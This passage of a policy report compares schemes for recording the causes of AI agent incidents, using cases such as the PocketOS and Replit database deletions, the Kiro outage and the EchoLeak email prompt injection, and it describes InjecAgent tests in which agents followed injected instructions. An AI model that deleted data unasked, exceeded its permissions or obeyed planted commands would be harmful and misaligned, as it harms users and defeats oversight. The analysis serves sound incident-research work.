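The definition of a direct cause also fits agents poorly. It covers malfunctions and erroneous outputs, and its example is a self-driving car that misreads road signals. An agent that takes a step nobody asked for may not have misread anything. The form has no separate option for this, so a software bug and an agent's choice to delete a volume would get the same code.

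Other options group together people with very different roles. "Human error" covers developers, operators and users, so a reader couldn't tell from the label alone whether the mistake was Cursor's or PocketOS's. "Overreliance and intentional misuse" is broader still. Annex C's examples are a physician who accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnostic tool and someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. These might need different remedies, such as better training in the first case and a police investigation in the second.

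The answers would also depend on who filled in the form. For the Kiro outage, Amazon would presumably choose human error alone, while the employees who spoke to the Financial Times might also choose direct cause. Submitters must state their role and relation to the incident, so a reader could see whose view the record contains, even though the form doesn't settle such disputes. AIM's rationales don't show this, because they combine the articles' claims without attribution.

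Perset and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers may need more guidelines to get information about causes from those with privileged access. For agent incidents, this information would be logs and permission settings, which journalists and affected customers rarely have. They also encourage national authorities to test the framework, and they report no test of whether different people would select the same links.

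### Progress since 2025

Perset and colleagues expected the first practical test to come from open submissions to AIM, which would let anyone report an incident or add to an existing entry. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, which introduces the framework to a general audience, also presents open submissions as a future step. In early December 2026, 21 months after the framework came out, the OECD's methodology page still described the submission process as "currently being developed".

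The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the OECD's existing news-based entries into 14 thematic clusters and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. The themes, which include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, are subjects rather than causes. A rise in a theme's share may reflect journalists' interest as much as a change in the number of harms.

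The OECD seems to have accepted this limit. In May 2026 it called AIM an "automated monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources", and by October it had changed the description to an "automated media discourse monitor".

The OECD also plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. These would be much better evidence of causes than early news reports, since courts and regulators can demand documents and question witnesses. But they usually appear months or years after the event, so AIM would need a way to attach them to existing entries and revise the labels on those entries.

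## Two schemes built for agents: one role per record, or several breakdowns at once

The schemes described so far cover all kinds of AI, so an agent that deletes a database gets much the same codes as a program that misreads a photograph. Two schemes from the autumn of 2026 cover only agents, and they treat joint causes differently. In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues give each record one causal role, based on who acted. Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, classify what broke down between a person and an agent, and can assign several of their 12 failure modes to the same incident.

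### How the registry selects its records

The registry gives each event a permanent number, as the CVE list does for known software security flaws. According to the website that hosts it, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, every record needs a source the curators could retrieve and a sentence from that source confirming the event. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, court records and security researchers' write-ups, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. They exclude another 52 leads from the counts because they could not retrieve a source for them.

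Many of the 487 records aren't incidents in the OECD's sense. Kumar and colleagues treat harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence, and 184 (38 per cent) meet that test. Most of the rest show what could have happened. In June 2025, for example, researchers demonstrated that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, a flaw they called EchoLeak. The registry classifies it as a demonstration because nobody has documented harm to a customer.

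A separate field shows how each event came to light:

| Route to disclosure | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that somebody disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Because the route predicts harm so well, the 38 per cent mostly reflects how many vulnerability reports the registry contains. The share is also sensitive to individual publishers. Kumar and colleagues' main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and 24 per cent of these involve realised harm. A single security research site, Embrace The Red, is the first source for 75 of the 336. Without it the share would be 31 per cent, and without the ten largest sources it would be 40 per cent. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against treating any of these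 figures as the risk of deploying an agent.

### One role per record

Each record has exactly one of four causal roles:

| Causal role | Meaning | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | The AI system took the consequential step | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| AI as target | Somebody attacked or exposed the AI system | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| Human acted on output | A person took the step after relying on the system's output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
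| Elicitation only | Somebody merely got a response out of the system | 2 | 0 |

Coders can identify who acted more easily than they can name the main cause, which the AIID's Entity field records. To name the main cause of the PocketOS deletion, a coder must weigh the agent's role against the company's. Identifying who acted only requires knowing who sent the delete request, and Railway confirms that the agent did. The label "agent acted" also allows for a mistake by PocketOS, whereas "AI" as the main cause implies that the company's part was minor.

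In less obvious cases, where a system fetches a web page or file by itself and the request has consequences, Kumar and colleagues also count the request as the agent's action, provided no human choice came in between.

Agents acted in 380 records, or 78 per cent, but only 82 of those are safety failures without an adversary. The other 298 came to light as attacks, vulnerabilities or research demonstrations, so in most of them somebody had manipulated the agent or shown how to do it. The 78 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents are to blame. The role field doesn't distinguish an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instruction from one that deletes a database on its own initiative, so readers also need the disclosure route to tell them apart.

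### The flag for debatable cases

Kumar and colleagues flag the causal role as debatable in 113 records. These include 65 of the 380 agent-acted records (17 per cent) and 48 of the records with other roles (45 per cent), so the curator was much less certain when choosing a role other than "agent acted".

The flag makes it possible to calculate how much the doubtful cases matter. The figure at stake here is the share of agent-acted records with realised harm:

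1. With the roles as coded, the share is 124 of 380, or 33 per cent.
2. Without any of the debatable records, it is 100 of 315, or 32 per cent.
3. For the lowest possible share, every debatable record with harm moves out of the agent-acted group, and every debatable record without harm moves in or stays. The result is 27 per cent.
4. For the highest, the debatable records with harm move in or stay and those without harm move out. The result is 42 per cent.

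The two extremes imply that about 30 of the 48 debatable records outside the group involve realised harm. The share then ranges from roughly 100 of 373 to roughly 155 of 370. The agent-acted group itself could contain anywhere from 315 to 428 records, or 65 to 88 per cent of the registry.

No other single-choice field examined so far comes with a calculation like this, and the AIID could copy the idea for its Entity field with little work. But the flag only covers doubt about who acted, so a count of flagged records can't replace a count of joint causes. The harm in the PocketOS incident was jointly caused, but its record wouldn't need the flag because nobody disputes who sent the request. The Kiro record probably would need it, because the account of Kiro's decision comes from unnamed sources.

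### Autonomy in the event itself

The registry's autonomy field has four levels: assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. Coders choose the highest level of independent action seen in the event, regardless of how the product is marketed. This avoids a weakness of the OECD's reporting form, where submitters report the most that a system can do.

Kumar and colleagues use three cases to define the boundaries between levels of autonomy. They place EchoLeak at the assistant level because Copilot retrieved the malicious email while answering a user's request and had no continuing task of its own. They classify Replit's agent as semi-autonomous because it ran several destructive commands without approval for each one but was working on a task the user had given it. They classify Remoteli, a social media bot, as fully autonomous because it chose and published posts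 in a continuous loop.

Harm seems to rise steeply with autonomy among the 336 records in the main analysis. The last column below adds the safety failures and the attacks seen in the wild, the two routes that usually involve real harm.

| Autonomy level | Records | Share with realised harm | Share that are attacks in the wild or safety failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
| Approval-gated copilot | 25 | 8% | 8% |
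| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% |

The two percentages rise together. Researchers publish many harmless demonstrations of attacks on assistants, while reports about fully autonomous systems more often concern something that went wrong in use. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every level had the same mix of disclosure routes, they got 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent, with no steady rise. These adjusted figures are fragile, since the main analysis has only two approval-gated records of attacks in the wild or safety failures, but they still show that the raw pattern is poor evidence that autonomy causes harm.

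### The fields that stayed empty

Assigning a single causal role would lose little information if other fields recorded the rest of what happened. Enkrypt AI's *Submit an incident* lists several fields that could, including what triggered the event, whether a safeguard existed and whether it worked. The full scheme also has fields for the agent's tool access, its authority and whether its actions were reversible. Together, these fields would cover most of what a user sets up.

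In practice these fields are nearly useless. Tool access is unknown in all 487 records, and in 390 of them, or 80 per cent, the sources contain no information on how any control performed. Kumar and colleagues also found too little information on authority, reversibility and financial loss to analyse them. When a source lacks information, they rightly record "unknown" and never treat the gap as proof that no safeguard existed. As a result, the registry contains a great deal about what agents did but very little about what people had allowed them to do.

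The sources partly explain the gaps, since press reports seldom describe permissions. But they can't fully explain why the tool access field is empty in every record. For incidents such as PocketOS, both the customer and the cloud host have described in detail what the agent's token could do, so the field is probably also empty because nobody has done the work of coding it yet.

Joint causes do appear in one part of the registry. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, has a top ten for agents, and Kumar and colleagues give each record every code from that list that the evidence supports. The 451 records within the list's scope have 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 (78 per cent) have more than one. The PocketOS record could have one code for tool misuse, where an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its privileges, and another for the abuse of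 identity and privileges.

These codes are useful for finding similar cases, but they are weaker evidence than the average suggests. In 175 records, fixed rules produced all the codes. The categories also overlap, so two codes may describe the same mechanism. A code for the abuse of privileges doesn't show whether the user granted too many privileges, the supplier offered no narrower option, or the agent took privileges it found.

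### Failures without an attacker

The 92 safety failures are the records closest to the Replit and PocketOS deletions. They include destructive commands, posts that agents published without being asked, and robots or vehicles that lost control without outside interference. Real harm followed in 87 of them.

Kumar and colleagues compare these records with InjecAgent, a widely known safety test, to find out whether it would have caught such failures. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 ordinary user requests with 62 malicious instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one case, a user asks an agent for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews is an attacker's instruction to book an appointment. The agent fails if it makes the booking. An agent based on GPT-4 followed the attacker's instructions in 24 per cent of the tests, and in 47 per cent when the instructions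 began with an order to ignore all previous ones.

The tests leave out failures without an attacker and cover a narrow range of settings. Kumar and colleagues sort the settings where agents fail into 12 kinds, and the InjecAgent cases correspond to three of them: 434 resemble office assistants, 434 web-browsing agents, and 186 coding agents.

This describes the gap fairly but is a mild criticism of InjecAgent, which Zhan and colleagues built only to test for attacks. InjecAgent is also a single suite from 2024. Kumar and colleagues mention others, including AgentDojo, which pairs 629 attack cases with 97 ordinary tasks, but they made the detailed comparison only for InjecAgent.

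To cover the gap, they suggest tests that contain no malicious content and vary the workload, system state, permissions and means of recovery. A test modelled on PocketOS could give an agent a credential error to fix and leave a powerful token in a nearby file. Testers could repeat the run with a narrower token, or with a delay before deletions take effect, to see which change prevents the loss. This would be a but-for test of the user's configuration, which no incident record can provide.

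### Who did the coding, and for whom

One curator assigned or settled the original labels. A second person then checked all 487 records but could see those labels. People are more likely to accept a label they are shown than to choose it themselves, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no kappa. The registry therefore has no measure of how often two independent coders would choose the same causal role.

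The accounts of the labeling process also differ slightly. Enkrypt AI writes on the website that a rule engine classifies the records and a curator reviews them, while Kumar and colleagues describe a human curator who made or adjudicated the labels. Both can be true if the software proposes labels, but then the second reviewer was checking the results of an earlier review.

Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this conflict of interest could affect which events they collect and how they code them. Anaconda (2026) announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI on 4 August, a month before the registry's data freeze. The company advertises in its press release that Enkrypt AI had found more than 143,000 vulnerabilities in tools for agents within two months. A company that sells security for agents benefits from a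 long list of agent failures, especially ones that better security would have prevented.

Kumar and colleagues stress failures that involve no attacker and refuse to estimate risks or rank vendors, so the published results don't look like a sales pitch. Still, the best protection against bias would be for outsiders to recode a sample. Kumar and colleagues have prepared their data and code for release, but a planned correction process independent of their employer was not yet running in September.

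### The Carnegie Mellon failure modes

On 17 June 2026, Wang and colleagues took a snapshot of the two large human-edited repositories, with 2,249 records from AIAAIC and 1,505 from the AIID. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the repositories' own "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They excluded 135 that didn't involve an agent, 52 without an actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the harm was unrelated to how people and the agent interacted. The remaining 695 incidents date from 2016 to 2026.

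They define agents more broadly than this report does. Their incidents include Bing's chatbot declaring its love for a journalist, and an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. They coded 453 incidents (65 per cent) as low autonomy, where the user takes part in each step, and 242 (35 per cent) as high autonomy, where the agent takes the lead and the user delegates, approves or watches. The high-autonomy group is closer to what this report means by agents.

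Two of the researchers developed the failure modes by describing what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouping the descriptions and revising the groups in more than sixteen rounds. The modes fall into three stages: during the interaction, once something has gone wrong, and over time. The kappa figures come from 139 incidents, a fifth of the total, which the same two researchers coded independently.

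| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *During the interaction* | | | | |
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | 88 | 0.93 |
| Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 | 224 | 0.92 |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | 38 | 0.85 |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | 81 | 0.85 |
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | 261 | 0.89 |
| *When something is wrong* | | | | |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | 152 | 0.80 |
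| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | 60 | 0.91 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | 42 | 0.91 |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | 42 | 0.79 |
| *Over time* | | | | |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 | 56 | 0.74 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 | 44 | 0.89 |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | 54 | 0.81 |

Agreement is high, and kappa for the autonomy level is even higher, at 0.95. Coding each breakdown as a separate yes-or-no decision probably helps, because coders don't have to agree on which breakdown matters more. But these coders had spent months refining the definitions together, so people who learned the scheme from its codebook would probably agree less often. Each of the other 556 incidents had only one coder.

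The totals in the table add up to 1,142 across 695 incidents, an average of about 1.64 failure modes per incident. If every incident has at least one, then at most 447 (64 per cent) have more than one. The average is almost the same at both levels of autonomy, at 1.67 for low and 1.60 for high, so greater autonomy doesn't go with more breakdowns in these incidents.

A single mode can contain a joint cause, so the average of 1.64 modes is not a count of causes. Wang and colleagues use the Replit deletion to illustrate insufficient control, where a user can't easily pause, redirect or limit an agent. In that case, the freeze existed only as an instruction, the platform had no lock to enforce it, and the agent ran the commands anyway. A reader who sees only the label can't tell these three causes apart.

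### Boundaries, authority and time to intervene

The most common mode is boundary violation, in which an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated in the current task. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The mode also covers cases in which users didn't know what an agent could reach, which Wang and colleagues found to be the same breakdown described from another position. A boundary violation can therefore come from the agent's choice, from permissions that were wider than the user realised, or from both. It occurs in 38 per cent of incidents at either level of autonomy.

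Overextension of delegated authority takes longer to develop. A user grants a permission for one purpose, and the agent later uses it for something else because nobody withdrew or narrowed it. Microsoft Copilot, for instance, could still return material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. This mode is the closest Wang and colleagues have to a category for user configuration. It occurs in 12 per cent of the high-autonomy incidents and 4 per cent of the low-autonomy ones.

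Their high-autonomy example is Kiro, which had an engineer's elevated permissions when it caused the outage at Amazon. Those permissions alone justify the high-autonomy code, whether or not Kiro also bypassed a second person's approval, which is disputed.

The failure mode "no timely intervention" means that people can see a failure but have no real chance to stop it before it takes effect. Of the 60 incidents with this mode, 54 are at high autonomy, which is 22 per cent of all high-autonomy incidents, compared with 1 per cent of the others. An agent works in many steps, which could leave time to step in, but in these cases nobody could do so in time. At a financial services firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records after a request that looked like routine administration. The firm had no approval step before the export, and the operation appeared in its log only after the data had left.

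PocketOS is another of their examples, because the deletion took nine seconds. The code doesn't fit perfectly, since nobody seems to have been watching at the time. But it does record the effect of Railway's immediate deletion, which most of the other schemes don't count. It doesn't record Railway's name.

The next table applies both schemes to the four incidents. The registry roles and the last column are judgements based on the published definitions.

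| Incident | Likely role in the registry | Mode it illustrates for Wang and colleagues | Other modes that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Agent acted | Insufficient control | Boundary violation |
| PocketOS | Agent acted | No timely intervention | Boundary violation |
| Kiro | Agent acted, with the flag for debatable cases | Overextension of delegated authority | Boundary violation, if Kiro chose to delete the environment |
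| Anthropic tests | Agent acted | None, because Anthropic disclosed them after the June snapshot | Boundary violation; failure goes undetected |

The registry role is the same in all four rows, apart from the flag, so it doesn't distinguish these cases. The failure modes do, and they point to different remedies: an enforceable freeze for Replit, a delay before deletion for PocketOS, and narrower permissions for Kiro. They don't show who should have provided the remedy, which was the platform at Replit and an outside supplier at PocketOS.

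### Does the configuration matter more than the model?

Wang and colleagues conclude from their corpus that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is deployed as well as on its model. Part of the responsibility for a failure therefore belongs to whoever chose the configuration. Wang and colleagues also argue that common safeguards cover less than people assume. All 12 failure modes occur at both levels of autonomy, so reducing autonomy changes the form of a failure without ruling it out. An approval step can be missing for the operation that matters, or can become a formality. Testing the model alone doesn't show whether a user could have stopped the agent.

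The four incidents support much of this, particularly the point about approval steps. But the corpus can't show how much of a harm came from the configuration, because it contains no pairs of cases in which the same model did the same task under two configurations. Wang and colleagues propose making that comparison in future evaluations.

The paper acknowledges other weaknesses in the comparison. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so differences between the two groups may come from newer technology or from changes in what journalists report. Two-thirds of the incidents used to develop the modes were low autonomy, and a set of mostly autonomous agents might have led to different categories. The two autonomy levels are also coarse. A user who approves a plan before the agent starts and a user who only reads a summary afterwards both count as high autonomy, although only the first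 could have prevented the harm.

Coverage is also limited, because public records favour severe harms, consumer products and stories in English, and the taxonomy leaves out failures that happen entirely between agents. To estimate how many relevant incidents their search had missed, Wang and colleagues screened 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over, and 23 (8.2 per cent) qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents, or roughly a quarter of those it should have found. All 23 fitted the existing modes, which is some evidence that the categories are complete.

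### What the repositories leave out

Wang and colleagues list five facts about an agent incident that neither AIAAIC nor the AIID records. They can all be filled in, at least roughly, for PocketOS:

| Missing fact | PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Level of autonomy | High |
| Number of actions between the last human input and the harm | At least two: the search for a token and the delete request |
| Whether there was a checkpoint | None for delete requests sent by software |
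| Whether anyone could undo the outcome | Yes, from backups that Railway held off site |
| Who bore the harm | PocketOS, car rental firms and their customers |

The list slightly understates what the AIID records. The AIID has a field for harmed parties and, through CSET's optional taxonomy, an autonomy level for some older incidents. The other three facts are missing. Recording them would be more useful than adding another field for the main cause, because each describes something an organisation could change. Coders with good evidence should also usually agree on them, because they are matters of fact.

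Wang and colleagues compared the records whose titles contain the word "agent" in AIAAIC and the AIID. AIAAIC had 20 and the AIID had 16. Only six incidents appeared in both, or 20 per cent of the 30 different incidents. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a count from either repository alone would miss a large share of agent incidents, even if its fields were perfect.

The overlap in the wider search was much lower. Wang and colleagues found 29 duplicates among 979 records, equal to about 3 per cent of the 950 left after removing them. Perhaps both repositories are especially likely to record incidents with "agent" in the title. The comparison of titles and descriptions may also have missed some duplicates, in which case the 695 incidents include a few events twice.

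### A main code with secondary codes

One compromise is to give each incident one main code and any number of secondary ones. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies this approach to 62 agent incidents, 35 of them from the AIID. The codes refer to four layers at which an organisation could control its agents: the individual agent, groups of agents, human supervision, and day-to-day operations such as monitoring and rollback. The main code is the earliest layer that would have stopped the failure if it had worked properly.

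The individual agent is the main layer in 52 of the 62 incidents (84 per cent). Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that their rule favours this result, because a well-designed limit on a single agent could also have contained many failures of supervision. The main codes alone do not show how often the layers overlap. When secondary codes are included, 51 incidents (82 per cent) involve more than one layer, and the average incident involves 2.61 layers. Of the 52 incidents coded mainly to the individual agent, 36 also involve human supervision and 43 also involve operations.

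The secondary codes are also much less reliable. Telukunta and colleagues had language models extract the facts, then applied fixed rules to choose the layers. Kappa for the main code was 0.83 when one model was given two versions of the same instructions, and 0.64 between models from two different companies. Those two companies' models disagreed mostly about whether a case belonged in the study. Their average overlap on the secondary codes was only 0.17, where 1 means identical sets of codes and 0 means no codes in common. The claim that most agent failures involve several layers depends on these secondary codes.

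Human coders who allow several labels seem to do better. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) covers 547 GitHub problem reports about coding agents, and its coders assigned several labels because many reports described more than one failure. They trained by coding 100 reports together, then worked independently, and a third person led a discussion of each disagreement until everyone agreed. This process is slow, but Wang and colleagues' kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 also came from people who had discussed the definitions at length. No study has yet shown that language models can match such coders on a multi-label scheme for agents.

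## Recording a chain of causes, and the evidence it needs

A multi-label field can list every cause of an incident, but it can't show how one cause led to another. A chain of causes records these links in order. At PocketOS, the stored token did no harm until the agent searched for a way to delete a volume, and the deletion became a crisis because Railway carried it out immediately. Recording a chain doesn't require choosing a main cause, but it does require evidence for each link, much of which the press never reports.

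### Four levels of causes in aviation

Aviation researchers have long treated accidents as chains of causes. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, cite estimates that human error contributes to 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. They compare blaming the crew alone to telling patients they are sick without looking for the illness. They write that even identifying a "primary" cause is "fraught with problems".

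Their system, HFACS for short, builds on the work of James Reason, who separated active failures from latent ones. An active failure is typically the crew's last unsafe act before a crash. A latent failure, such as poor training, can go unnoticed for weeks or longer before it affects a flight. Shappell and Wiegmann developed their categories from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and arranged them in four levels, starting with the one closest to the accident:

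| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors of skill, decision or perception; violations of the rules, whether habitual or exceptional |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Fatigue, illness, limited ability, poor preparation and poor coordination among the crew |
| Unsafe supervision | Too little guidance, badly planned operations, known problems that supervisors left alone, and supervisors' own violations |
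| Organisational influences | Money, staff and equipment; the working atmosphere; procedures and schedules |

In January 1982 an airliner crashed into the Potomac River outside Washington. The first officer had warned that the engine instruments looked abnormal, but the captain dismissed the warnings and took off in icing conditions with too little thrust. A record that allows only one cause would probably name the captain's decision. An HFACS coder would also record the pilots' poor communication as a precondition and ask who had paired them, which is a matter of supervision. Shappell and Wiegmann suggest that the pairing was perhaps equally responsible, although the official report didn't specifically address it.

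NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. The *ASRS Coding Form* (2024) lists 17 contributing factors, including company policy, staffing, software and weather, and an analyst can select several. The analyst also picks one primary problem from the same 17 options plus "Ambiguous". Other fields record which groups failed to communicate, and whether a component had a design problem, failed, malfunctioned or was "improperly operated".

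The primary problem field still allows only one choice, a weakness it shares with the AI Incident Database's Entity field. But an analyst who picks "Software and Automation" can also record the staffing and the company policy.

### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this way of thinking to agents. They sort causes into three types.

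System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). System factors can combine. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users too much. OpenAI suspected that several changes had together caused the problem, although each had looked beneficial on its own.

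Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of an agent and cover its task, its tools and the information available to it. Examples include a vague instruction, a web page with an attacker's commands hidden in it, and tools that give the agent more access than its task requires. The permissions a user grants therefore fit naturally here. Ezell and colleagues mention excessive access in their main text but omit it from the longer checklist in their appendix. A coder who worked only from the checklist could miss excessive access, which was the most important human contribution to the PocketOS deletion.

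Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent does with its inputs. Ezell and colleagues divide them into four steps, and illustrate each with a coding agent that has to add payments through the company Stripe to a website:

- **Observation:** the agent overlooks a relevant part of the existing code and plans to build a duplicate.
- **Understanding:** it doesn't realise that subscriptions require repeated, automatic billing.
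- **Decision-making:** it designs its own form for card details, although Stripe supplies a safer one.
- **Action execution:** it writes the code but leaves out proper error handling.

Cognitive errors are visible flaws in an agent's behaviour, so the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. They arise from system and contextual factors and come just before the harm in the chain. A coder can file the same factor under two types if that helps to find a remedy. For example, developers might fix a badly specified goal by redesigning the agent's reward or by explaining the task better.

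The scheme has a separate place for user configuration, agent decisions and third-party design, unlike any of the single-choice fields. It is weaker than HFACS on management, because a company's decision to let an agent work unattended has no level of its own and would have to count as context. Ezell and colleagues report no test of whether two investigators would produce the same chain from the same evidence.

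### Which evidence tests which factor

Each entry in a chain starts as a hypothesis. Ezell and colleagues match the three types of factor to the records that could confirm or refute them, roughly as follows:

| Evidence | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and scaffolding logs | Yes | No | No |
| User's prompts and outside information, such as web pages | No | Yes | No |
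| Model's written reasoning, responses and actions, with timestamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documents and change logs | Yes | No | No |
| Tool versions, permissions, state and errors | No | Yes | No |
| Exact settings and access to the model, mainly for reruns | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Investigators have fewer kinds of evidence for cognitive errors than for other causes. They can test for one only with a rerun or a record of what the model wrote and did. A journalist can find a cloud host's documentation online and ask a customer about a token, but can't see what the agent read just before it acted.

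Ezell and colleagues say an incident report should identify the exact model and system version, describe the tools and what they let the agent do, and include relevant log extracts without sensitive details. They say developers and deployers should keep the full logs, the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, and a note of how the agent gained access, in case investigators ask for them. The access note would distinguish an agent that uses a password its user supplied from one that finds a password in a file. The public databases hold none of these logs. The Agent Incident Registry has a field for tool access, but the field is empty.

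### What public sources leave open about EchoLeak

An investigator can trace part of the chain of causes in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, without logs. The attacker hid instructions in an email, and the user didn't have to do anything for the attack to work. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers at Aim Labs reported it.

Ezell and colleagues can fill in part of each category from public information. One system factor is that the scaffolding failed to filter the malicious input or block the harmful output, but the scaffolding's design is secret. The email in the inbox is a contextual factor, although outsiders know little about which wordings would have worked. For the cognitive error, Copilot may either have failed to tell the hidden command from a request by its user, or have recognised the command as malicious and followed it anyway.

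The right repair depends on which of those two explanations is correct. If the model failed to identify the source of the command, developers could mark outside text more clearly. If it identified the source and complied anyway, clearer marking might achieve little, and developers would have to change how the model responds to such commands. To find out which happened and judge whether the fix was adequate, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change logs for Microsoft's defences. Specialists studied this flaw closely and described it in public, but most agent incidents leave far less evidence.

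### The PocketOS deletion, link by link

The PocketOS incident is a better test because both the customer and the cloud host published long accounts. The table uses the categories from Ezell and colleagues and adds supervision from HFACS. "Documented" has the same meaning as in the comparison of the four incidents. An entry is "inferred" if it relies only on one party's account or the agent's later explanation, and "unknown" if nobody has published evidence either way.

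| Link in the chain | Category | Status | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway deleted volumes at once when software requested it | Tools | Documented | Already settled |
| The token gave access to everything in the Railway account | Tools | Documented | Already settled |
| PocketOS kept the token in a file the agent could read | Tools | Documented | Already settled |
| The agent met a credential mismatch in the staging environment | Tools | Inferred | Error messages in Cursor's activity log |
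| Written rules told the agent to avoid destructive commands | System prompt and task | Inferred | Full text of the prompts and project rules |
| Cursor's protection against destructive commands didn't stop the request, for some reason | Scaffolding | Unknown | Cursor's scaffolding logs and the user's settings |
| The agent overlooked signs that the volume held live data | Observation | Unknown | Everything the agent read before the request |
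| The agent assumed that only staging would change | Understanding | Inferred | Reasoning it wrote before the request |
| The agent chose deletion although nobody had asked for it | Decision-making | Inferred | The user's prompts and the agent's earlier reasoning |
| The agent sent a valid delete request | Action execution, without error | Documented | Already settled |
| Training made the model more likely to guess than to ask | Training | Unknown | Anthropic's training records and reruns |
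| Nobody reviewed the request before it ran | Supervision | Inferred | Cursor's approval settings and log |

Four of the 12 entries are documented, five are inferred and three are unknown. Three of the documented entries concern tools and permissions that people had set up. The fourth is the delete request itself, which was technically correct. If the agent made an error, it did so earlier, at a stage where every entry is inferred or unknown.

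The sixth row shows why each entry in a chain needs a status. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying production systems. Nothing stopped the request in this case. The protection may have been off (a matter of user configuration), may not have covered requests sent over the web (a gap in Cursor's design), or may have been on and failed (an error). A coder who wrote "guardrail failure" would have chosen one of these explanations without evidence.

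A complete activity log from Cursor, including its settings and scaffolding, would settle or at least narrow seven of the eight open entries. For the eighth, training, an investigator would need Anthropic's help. The agent later wrote that it hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Railway's records of which environments used that volume would show whether the agent had picked a shared volume or the wrong one.

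Such evidence is often not kept for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and kept nothing under its agreements with some business customers. If the 30-day period applied here, Anthropic would have deleted its copy around 24 May 2026 unless somebody had asked it not to, though Cursor may have a copy of its own.

Even with the gaps, the chain is useful because each link points to a possible fix. Abdelwahab reports that Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well as volumes, and recommends a connection for agents that leaves no token on the user's computer. Crane wants tokens that customers can limit by operation and environment, backups stored apart from the data, and confirmations that an agent can't complete alone. He also argues that safety rules in a prompt are only advice and that the systems an agent calls must enforce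 them. Only Crane's point about prompts bears directly on the agent's behaviour, and the other changes would also protect customers from human error.

### What mandatory schemes require on causes

Regulators can demand logs that journalists can't get, so mandatory reporting could fill many of the gaps in evidence. The rules vary in how much they require companies to explain.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. Developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists nine items that these developers must report, including "the chain of events" and "a root cause analysis". The chain of events belongs in the initial report, due within two to 15 days depending on the harm. The root cause analysis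 can come in the final report, due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. In the meantime, the company must send updates every four weeks. This order makes sense because a company's first explanation can change, as Anthropic's did.

The root cause analysis focuses narrowly on the model's outputs. Companies must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. At PocketOS, the output was a delete request. Railway's immediate deletion made the request disastrous but didn't cause it, so it would fit better in the chain of events than in the root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues complained that a draft of the Code didn't explain how to carry out such an analysis, and the final version doesn't prescribe a method either.

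The European Commission issued a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Companies that sign the Code must monitor incident databases, media reports and research for incidents involving their models (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). Public databases could therefore also feed into the official reports.

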